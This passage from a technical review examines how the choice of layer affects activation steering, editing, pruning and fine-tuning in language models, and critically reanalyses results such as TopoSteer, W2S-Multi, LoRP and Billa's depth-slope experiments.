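The question format also affects the tree. In the data Nguyen and colleagues used, the answer that fits the behaviour is "Yes" for half the pairs and "No" for the rest. The effect of the answer word cancels in the average, but it splits the individual differences into two clusters, so some of the tree's length reflects the wording of the answers. In their example, removing this split left TopoSteer's five highest-scoring layers unchanged.

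### Testing TopoSteer against random layers

Nguyen and colleagues tested six personality-related behaviours in five models, steering one, two or three layers. For each behaviour, they built the vectors from about 700 pairs and tested them on 100 other questions. They also tried a version of TopoSteer that rescales every difference to length 1 before building the tree. The table shows the probability of the answer that fits the behaviour when all the chosen layers were steered at once, averaged over the one-, two- and three-layer settings.

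| Model | Unsteered | Random layers | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7% | 73.1% | 76.8% | 78.2% | 77.2% |
| Llama 8B | 77.6% | 83.2% | 84.2% | 84.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.3% | 62.5% | 64.9% | 62.3% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7% | 83.0% | 82.8% | 83.6% | 83.5% |
| Average | 75.3% | 77.5% | 78.8% | 78.9% | 81.5% |

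On average, the main version of TopoSteer does about as well as LayerNavigator, and both are only slightly better than choosing layers at random. The unit-length version scores higher, but nearly all of its lead comes from Qwen2.5 3B. On the other four models, it averages 82.8%, compared with 82.3% for LayerNavigator.

Nguyen and colleagues report that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in four. Their results match that count if TopoSteer is represented by its unit-length version throughout, or by the better of its two versions in each comparison. The main version won seven, tied one and lost seven. They quote gains from the main version for one model and from the unit-length version for another, so they seem to have used the better version each time, which would give TopoSteer two chances to win each comparison.

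The success of the unit-length version also weakens the argument for the method. Nguyen and colleagues criticise LayerNavigator for ignoring the lengths of the differences, but their more successful version discards those lengths too. That leaves only the scatter of their directions, which LayerNavigator counts against a layer.

In Qwen2.5 7B, the choice of layer hardly mattered. With one layer, random choice and LayerNavigator both scored 85.6%, and TopoSteer scored 85.8%. Nguyen and colleagues also added layers one at a time, recalculating the vectors and scores after each addition. With three layers chosen this way, random choice scored 86.8%, LayerNavigator 86.3% and TopoSteer 85.7%. All these results are close to the unsteered model's 85.2%, so they provide little evidence for or against any method of choosing layers.

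In Qwen2.5 3B, with conscientiousness as the target and three layers allowed, LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23, which gave 51.6%. The unit-length version chose layers 33 to 35, at the end of this 36-layer model, and reached 84.9%. A fixed vector added so late may do little more than make "Yes" or "No" more likely on every question. If the unsteered model favoured one answer too much, this could raise the average score without making the model behave more conscientiously. Separate results for questions where "Yes" fits the behaviour and questions where "No" does would help to rule this out.

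### Choosing a layer for each input

*Where to Steer* (2026) chooses a steering layer for each input instead of using one layer for all of them. In its method, W2S, the researchers steer training inputs at different candidate layers and record how well each layer works. They use these results to train a predictor to choose the best layer for a given input, so a new input needs only one steered run. The steering direction can stay the same when the layer changes.

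Nguyen and colleagues compared TopoSteer with W2S-Multi, a method by Nelwan and Wicaksono that chooses several layers for each input. On the same five models and six behaviours, W2S-Multi averaged 81.3% and the main version of TopoSteer averaged 78.9%. The improvement was largest in Qwen2.5 3B, at 6.3 points. W2S-Multi also reached 89.0% in Qwen2.5 7B, which the other methods had barely moved, so that model could be steered further than they had managed. With W2S-Multi, the whole evaluation took about 16 minutes instead of 8, and the generated text had a slightly higher average perplexity (14.5 compared with 13.8).

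Nguyen and colleagues left the unit-length version of TopoSteer out of this comparison. It had averaged 81.5%, about the same as W2S-Multi overall, but W2S-Multi scored higher on every model except Qwen2.5 3B.

W2S-Multi has two advantages over TopoSteer. It chooses different layers for different inputs, and it learns from trials which layers work. This comparison can't separate the effects of the two without also testing a fixed set of layers chosen from the same trials. When Wang and Lu ran that kind of test for Evidence Reset, most of the gain came from a well-chosen fixed layer.

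Steering many layers also reduces the dependence on picking the right one. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* varies the steering strength with depth along a bell curve. In tests of whether models report what they believe, this improved honesty more than steering a single layer in six of seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The curve's centre and width still have to be chosen, but a small mistake should matter less. If the curve has a standard deviation of four layers, moving its centre by one layer lowers the strength at the old centre by only 3%, whereas moving a single-layer intervention by one layer removes it from the old layer.

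## Do depth patterns hold across model families, sizes and architectures?

Sweeping through every layer of a large model takes a lot of computing, so it would save effort to reuse the best layer from a smaller or better-known one. Whether that is safe depends on what the two models have in common. Suppose steering works best at layer 13 of a 32-layer model. At least four results in an 80-layer model could count as the same pattern:

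- The best layer is again layer 13.
- The best layer has the same relative depth, 0.41, so it is layer 32 or 33.
- The curve has the same shape, such as a rise followed by a fall, but peaks at some other depth.
- The stages come in the same order. For example, both models gather facts about a subject before they copy the answer to the end of the prompt.

If a pattern occurs at the same layer number or relative depth in a new model, researchers know where to intervene, but if only its shape or order carries over, they still have to search among a smaller set of layers.

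The layer number alone is a poor guide to where to intervene in another model. GPT-2 XL and Gemma 3 12B both have 48 layers, but their golden layers for editing differed by up to 17 layers on the same dataset. Relative depth was a better guide for the two Llama 2 models that Tan and colleagues steered. It was less reliable across families in Raj's sweeps, where the best layers were much deeper in Qwen2.5 than in Llama and Mistral.

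### Which texts each layer treats as similar

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 language models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and TII, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Activations from different models have different lengths and coordinates, so nobody can compare them number by number. Wolfram and Schein instead compared which texts each layer places close together:

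1. Run 2,048 passages of web text through both models, and save the activation at the last token after every layer.
2. For each passage and each layer, find the 10 other passages with the most similar activations, measured by cosine similarity.
3. For every pair of layers, one from each model, calculate the average share of these neighbours that the two layers have in common.

If two layers share 7 of 10 neighbours for one passage and 5 of 10 for another, their score is 0.6. Neighbours chosen at random would give a score of about 0.005.

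For a passage about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared 7 of 10 nearest neighbours. Layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model shared 6. But layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model shared none. The neighbours changed with depth in much the same way in two models from different companies.

Wolfram and Schein report that in every pair of models they compared, the best-matching layers were at close to the same relative depth, and middle layers matched about as well as early and late ones.

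This is strong evidence that the models go through similar stages in the same order. The evidence that these stages occur at the same relative depth is weaker. In the ice-climbing example, the matching layers were at relative depths of 0.31 in Llama and 0.48 in Gemma. When Wolfram and Schein compared the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B with the 32-layer Mistral 7B, the early layers matched almost one to one, but a long stretch of middle layers in Llama 3.1 70B matched only a few layers in Mistral 7B. They say that the first 15 to 20 layers generally match one to one, but layer 15 is at a relative depth of 0.47 in Mistral 7B and 0.19 in Llama 3.1 70B.

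Using the relative depth of a good early layer in a small model to choose a layer in a larger one could therefore lead someone too deep. Layer 10 of 32 would become layer 25 of 80, although the closest match may be near layer 10. Wolfram and Schein suggest that models of any size have to parse their input, while the middle layers do more abstract work that a small model can compress. They did not test this explanation.

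Their statistical test doesn't settle the matter either. If the larger model has n layers and the smaller has m, the test treats layer i of the larger and layer j of the smaller as corresponding when

j ≤ i ≤ j + n − m.

Between an 80-layer model and a 32-layer model, layer 10 of the smaller one corresponds to every layer from 10 to 58 of the larger one, and 61% of all possible layer pairs count as corresponding. In every pair of models, corresponding layers were more similar on average than other layers, even after Wolfram and Schein allowed for neighbouring layers being alike (the largest p-value was 0.005). But two models could also pass this test if their layers matched by number, counted from either the first layer or the last.

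The match also depends on the input. When one model was given English books and the other German translations, corresponding layers were only weakly similar, and the middle layers matched best. Gemma 2 9B and its instruction-tuned version had similar activations at all depths on web text, but their later layers diverged on instructions. Many steering and unlearning experiments give instructions to instruction-tuned models, so similarity on web text may overstate how well findings about late layers transfer between models.

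Similar neighbours also don't guarantee that an intervention will work in both models. Many of the neighbours in the first ice-climbing comparison ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Since the activations came from the last token, the two layers may have been responding only to how the passages ended.

### Emotion steering at matched depths

Intervening at the same relative depths in several models directly tests whether depth patterns hold across them. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with three models of about 8 billion parameters: Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, which have 36 layers each, and Ministral 3, which has 34.

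For each of six emotions, they averaged a model's activations on images showing that emotion and subtracted the average over all six. They then removed directions along which activations varied strongly among neutral images. They showed the model a photograph of a face, added the resulting vector at every image token, and asked how the person felt. The vector was half as long as the average activation at the layer where they added it.

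Each score in the table is the change in the chosen emotion's log-probability minus the average change for the other five. If the chosen emotion's log-probability rises by 2.0 and the others fall by an average of 0.5, the score is 2.5.

| Relative depth | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Ministral 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25–0.26 | 9.58 | 1.93 | 2.30 |
| 0.39–0.41 | 9.45 | 2.12 | 2.78 |
| 0.50 | 9.23 | 2.77 | 2.34 |
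| 0.67–0.68 | 6.89 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 0.85–0.86 | 1.30 | 0.37 | 0.85 |

All three models were easiest to steer at relative depths between 0.25 and 0.50 and hard to steer near the output. Relative depth would have been a useful guide, because steering at 0.50 gave at least 84% of each model's best score, but it wouldn't have identified the peak. A depth of 0.25 was best for Qwen3-VL but gave only 70% of InternVL3.5's best score. Because 0.25 was the earliest depth tested, Qwen3-VL's true peak may be even earlier.

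The three models are not fully independent, since the language part of InternVL3.5 comes from Qwen3. Yet the peaks of the two related models, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, were the furthest apart. This may mean little, because the Qwen3-VL curve is almost flat between 0.25 and 0.50.

Part of the shared decline comes from adding the vectors to image tokens, which have little or no influence left in the last few layers. At a depth of 0.67 in Qwen3-VL, adding the vectors to the start of the answer worked nearly as well, but Xing and colleagues compared layers only for the image tokens. The best layer might be later for the answer's tokens. They also warn that the ranking of layers might change if the vectors were scaled differently.

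They also tested whether vectors from one model work in another at a matched depth. Emotion vectors from Ministral 3 had almost no effect when added directly to Qwen3-VL. They then ran 3,000 photographs of neutral faces through both models and found the rotation that best aligned the activations at about two-thirds of the depth. After this rotation, the Ministral vectors raised the log-probability of the chosen emotion by 4.11, compared with 4.96 for Qwen3-VL's own vectors. With a rotation based on everyday photographs, the rise was 3.33.

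This is better evidence of a shared function than similar neighbours are, because the translated vectors changed the answers. But it doesn't show that the layers need to be at matched depths, since Xing and colleagues translated only between layers about two-thirds of the way through. One could test this by translating the same vectors into Qwen3-VL at several depths and checking whether two-thirds works best.

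### Redundancy in Llama and Qwen

In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that layer similarity differs clearly between model families. They measured the cosine similarity between the activations entering every pair of layers, averaged over tokens of web text. In the Llama, Olmo and Mistral models, similarity fell quickly as the layers got further apart, so each layer resembled mainly its neighbours. In two Qwen3 models, even distant layers were fairly similar.

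They summarise this with the Representation Locality Score:

RLS = −log₂(average similarity over all pairs of layers).

An average similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 1, and an average of 0.25 gives a score of 2. A higher score is meant to indicate more local redundancy. The table converts each score back into an average similarity. It also compares the perplexity of models pruned using Block Influence to select deletions with that of models pruned using LoRP, the method Yun and colleagues propose.

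| Model | Layers | RLS | Average similarity | Layers deleted | Perplexity, Block Influence | Perplexity, LoRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.149 | 0.45 | 7 | 67.2 | 42.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 32 | 0.941 | 0.52 | 7 | 30.0 | 24.8 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 40 | 0.926 | 0.53 | 11 | 357.9 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 0.685 | 0.62 | 7 | 262.7 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 0.644 | 0.64 | 11 | 276.5 | 37.4 |

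The number of layers can't explain the difference, since Mistral Nemo and Qwen3 14B both have 40. Size doesn't seem to matter much either, because the two Qwen3 models have similar scores, but Qwen3 is the only family tested at more than one size. Yun and colleagues list normalisation, the ratio of depth to width and the training recipe among the possible causes, and say that separating their effects would require training models for that purpose.

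The score doesn't really measure locality. If every pair of layers has a similarity of 0.5, the score is 1, even though the network isn't local at all. The score is also 1 if half the pairs have a similarity of 1 and the rest have 0, and that network could be highly local. A large component that stays the same throughout the network would also raise every similarity. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that the score is only a summary, and the full set of similarities is better evidence for their claim.

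The layers that LoRP deletes partly follow from how the method works, so they support the claim less than they seem to. LoRP uses the score to decide how many groups to sort the layers into: two for Llama 3.1 8B and four for Qwen3 8B. It first tries to delete one layer from each group, then takes the rest from the most redundant group. When deleting seven layers, it removed layers 10 and 22–27 from Llama, and layers 3, 11, 20 and 29–32 from Qwen3. The deletions fall in two regions in Llama and four in Qwen3, matching the number of groups. In both models, the longest run of deleted layers is still late in the network.

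The perplexity results are more mixed. Choosing layers with LoRP instead of Block Influence lowered perplexity only moderately in Llama and Olmo, but by a factor of about seven to nine in the two Qwen3 models. A difference in redundancy doesn't fully explain this, because the factor was also seven in Mistral Nemo, where redundancy is supposed to be local. On nine multiple-choice tests, LoRP's advantage was under one point in Llama and Mistral Nemo, about two points in Olmo and Qwen3 14B, and about five in Qwen3 8B.

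Other pruning methods remove different layers from the same models. Shortened LLaMA, an older method, deleted layers 8–12, 25 and 26 from Llama 3.1 8B and layers 2, 15–18, 20 and 21 from Qwen3 8B. Three of these deletions matched LoRP's in Llama, but only one did in Qwen3. Shortened LLaMA's perplexities, 18.6 for Llama and 21.1 for Qwen3, were lower than LoRP's, but its accuracy on the nine tests was also lower. The layers selected by the searches that Kim and colleagues compared also overlapped less in Qwen3 than in the Llama models. There may well be more ways to prune Qwen3 than Llama, but the methods did not all select the same region in either family.

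The Qwen results also limit how far the evidence for shared stages can be generalised, because Wolfram and Schein did not include any models from Alibaba, Qwen's developer. Qwen has differed from other models in several comparisons, including Raj's steering sweeps and the study that found early attention unusually important for recalling facts. The two similarity results are still compatible, because a model could sort texts in the same order of stages as Llama while its residual stream changes direction less.

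### What fine-tuning changes

The most widely supported pattern is that fine-tuning changes activations near the output the most. Billa made 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models. The main results come from nine small models: three versions of BERT (including RoBERTa), four transformers that generate text, and two non-transformers, Mamba and RWKV. The other six were OPT and Pythia models with 1.3 to 6.9 billion parameters. Billa's erasure tests on BERT were a side experiment.

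Each run measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations:

1. Run 290 short inputs through the model and save the average activation for each input at seven relative depths, from 0.10 to 1.00.
2. Fine-tune the model and repeat the measurement.
3. At each depth, centre the two sets of activations, scale them to the same overall size, and rotate one to fit the other as closely as possible.
4. Measure the distance that remains, which is 0 if the sets are identical apart from the rotation and scaling, and fit a straight line through the seven distances.

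If the distance rises steadily from 0.05 at a depth of 0.10 to 0.50 at a depth of 1.00, the slope is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5. A positive slope means activations changed more in layers nearer the output.

Billa paired each of the nine small models with four or five training tasks, which made 38 combinations, and trained each combination in five standard ways. The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs and nearly flat, at −0.03, in the other.

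Two of the five training methods favour late layers by design, which makes the count slightly weaker evidence. One freezes the bottom half of the network, so activations there can barely change, and the other uses smaller learning rates for earlier layers. But those methods don't explain the result, because 113 of the 114 runs without them also had positive slopes. Slopes were also positive in all 12 combinations of the larger models and training tasks.

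The curve therefore has the same direction in all these models, but its shape varies. Using a second similarity measure, Billa also calculated the share of the total change over the seven depths that appeared at the last one. This share averaged 37% in RoBERTa, 47% in Pythia, 57% in RWKV, 69% in Mamba, 98% in GPT-2 and 100% in OPT. The most extreme figures may partly reflect the measure, because a few very large coordinates can dominate it. Even so, "later layers change more" could mean a gradual rise through half the network or a jump at the very end.

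If only the last few layers are trained, the number needed varies by model and task. When Billa continued training models on their original task, training 2 of Mamba's 24 layers brought its loss within 5% of what full fine-tuning achieved, while BERT needed 6 of 12. On another task, SimCSE, both models needed all their layers trained.

### Making every layer's update the same size

Later layers could change more simply because training makes larger updates to their weights. To test this, Billa rescaled every layer's update after each training step so that

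‖change in the layer's weights‖ / ‖the layer's weights‖ = 0.001.

Suppose two layers each have weights of length 100, and the optimiser proposes an update of length 0.02 for the early layer and 0.4 for the late one. The control multiplies the first update by 5 and the second by 0.25, so both have length 0.1 and keep their original directions.

The control covered five small transformers with two designs. In a sequential block, the MLP reads the residual stream after the attention part has added its output. In a parallel block, both parts read the same stream, and the layer adds their outputs together. If A is attention and M is the MLP,

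sequential: x + A(x) + M(x + A(x)),

parallel: x + A(x) + M(x).

The table shows the slope in an ordinary run, then the slope with equal updates. "Original task" means predicting the next word, or hidden words for BERT. In the second task, the model fills in longer gaps. SimCSE and Barlow Twins train the model to produce similar representations for two versions of the same sentence.

| Model | Block | Original task | Filling gaps | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
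|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.27, 0.24 | 0.23, 0.24 | 0.55, 0.67 | 0.64, 0.67 |
| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.21, 0.30 | 0.19, 0.39 | 0.33, −0.23 | 0.30, 0.35 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.51, 0.61 | 0.44, 0.60 | 0.85, −0.01 | 0.65, 0.38 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.13, 0.00 | 0.18, 0.02 | 0.42, −0.11 | 0.28, −0.24 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.27, 0.16 | 0.31, 0.16 | 0.40, −0.15 | 0.28, −0.16 |

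With equal updates, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases for sequential blocks, and it often became steeper. For parallel blocks, it clearly survived only in CodeGen, on the first two tasks. (Billa counts Pythia's slope of 0.02 as a collapse when comparing the two designs, but as a survival when comparing tasks.)

The training task mattered too, since the SimCSE slope disappeared in all four models that generate text. This may be due more to the control than to the models. SimCSE produces almost no gradient in their early layers, so the control enlarges a tiny update that is mostly noise to full size. That would change the early layers in ways that ordinary training never does.

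In Billa's tests, the difference between the designs did not hold at larger sizes. On the original task, the slope with equal updates fell from 0.30 in OPT-125M to 0.10 in OPT-1.3B, while in Pythia it rose from zero at 160 million parameters to 0.27 at 1.4 billion. On these figures the gap reversed, with the parallel model (Pythia) having the steeper slope at the larger size, though Billa describes the gap as narrowing. Each larger model had only one such run, and the families also differ in their training data, so the block design may not be the cause.

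### One curve with several causes

In ordinary training on the original task, the slope changed little with model size. OPT's stayed between 0.18 and 0.22 from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and Pythia's stayed between 0.13 and 0.17 over a similar range. The part of the slope that remained when updates were made equal changed a great deal with size, so the effect of size was visible only with this control.

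For example, suppose two networks both have a slope of 0.2 after ordinary training. In the first, activations respond equally to weight changes at any depth, but training changes the late weights more. In the second, training changes all the weights equally, but late activations respond more strongly. Making the updates equal at every depth would reduce the slope to 0 in the first network and leave it at 0.2 in the second. An ordinary sweep would give the same result for both networks, but a remedy that works in one could fail in the other.

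Billa's control equalises the updates across layers, but change can still build up with depth, so a slope that remains under this control doesn't prove that late layers are more specialised. The activations after layer 10, for example, include the effects of new weights in layers 1 to 9. If every layer moved the stream by the same small amount in the same direction, the total shift after l layers would be proportional to l. In the idealised network described earlier, the stream's length grows only as √l, so the shift relative to that length would also grow as √l. It would double between layers 4 and 16 even though every layer had changed equally.

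The measured curve also does not reliably show where training is most useful. Billa placed small trainable additions either in the layers whose activations had changed most or in random layers. The most-changed layers did better in five of six comparisons on Mamba, but results on BERT were mixed. Spreading the same number of trainable weights over all the layers gave the lowest loss in most cases.

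### Models without attention

Researchers can use Mamba to test whether a depth pattern depends on attention. Mamba is a state-space model, which processes text from left to right and carries a running summary forward instead of using attention to access earlier tokens directly. If information about a subject followed the same route in Mamba as in a transformer, attention couldn't be the only reason for it.

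*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* concluded that Mamba has much in common with a transformer of similar size when recalling facts. In causal tracing, components in the middle layers had strong effects at the subject's last token, and later layers mattered most at the end of the prompt. Rank-one edits at particular locations could insert new facts. The paper also adapted attention knockout to trace the flow of information.

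We would expect the late effect at the end of the prompt in any model. The middle-layer effect at the subject is more informative because nothing in the architecture obviously requires it. These results support the view that models share an order of stages, and perhaps that the stages occur in a similar region of the network, but not that they occur at exactly the same relative depth.

For fine-tuning, Billa found positive slopes in both Mamba and RWKV, a recurrent network. The equal-update control didn't extend easily to the way these two models group their weights, so the cause of their slopes is still unknown. Among image classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer lost local control of a misleading background at similar median depths. These results cover only one or two models of each kind, so they don't show how any architecture behaves in general.

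### Sizes and designs still to be tested

The largest model tested varies widely between experiments. It has 70 billion parameters in the neighbour comparison, 14 billion in the redundancy comparison and 6.9 billion in the ordinary fine-tuning runs. The equal-update control goes up to only 1.4 billion, and above 350 million it covers only one training task. The full sweep of emotion steering used models of about 8 billion parameters. Xing and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, using translated vectors that combined all three original models, but only at about two-thirds of the way through the network.

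None of these comparisons includes a model with more than 70 billion parameters. Extrapolating to larger models is risky because the fine-tuning results changed considerably between 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and because the middle layers seem to stretch as models grow. The most useful next step would be a sweep across several model sizes in one family, all trained on the same data. It should match early layers both by layer number and by relative depth, since the neighbour comparison suggests that the two can produce different results.

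The emotion-steering, redundancy and fine-tuning comparisons did not include any mixture-of-experts models. Each expert layer in these models contains several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Deleting a whole layer would remove all its experts, but a rank-one edit to one expert would affect only the tokens that the router sends there. If the router sent the subject's last token to a different expert when the question was rephrased, the edit could fail even at the right depth.
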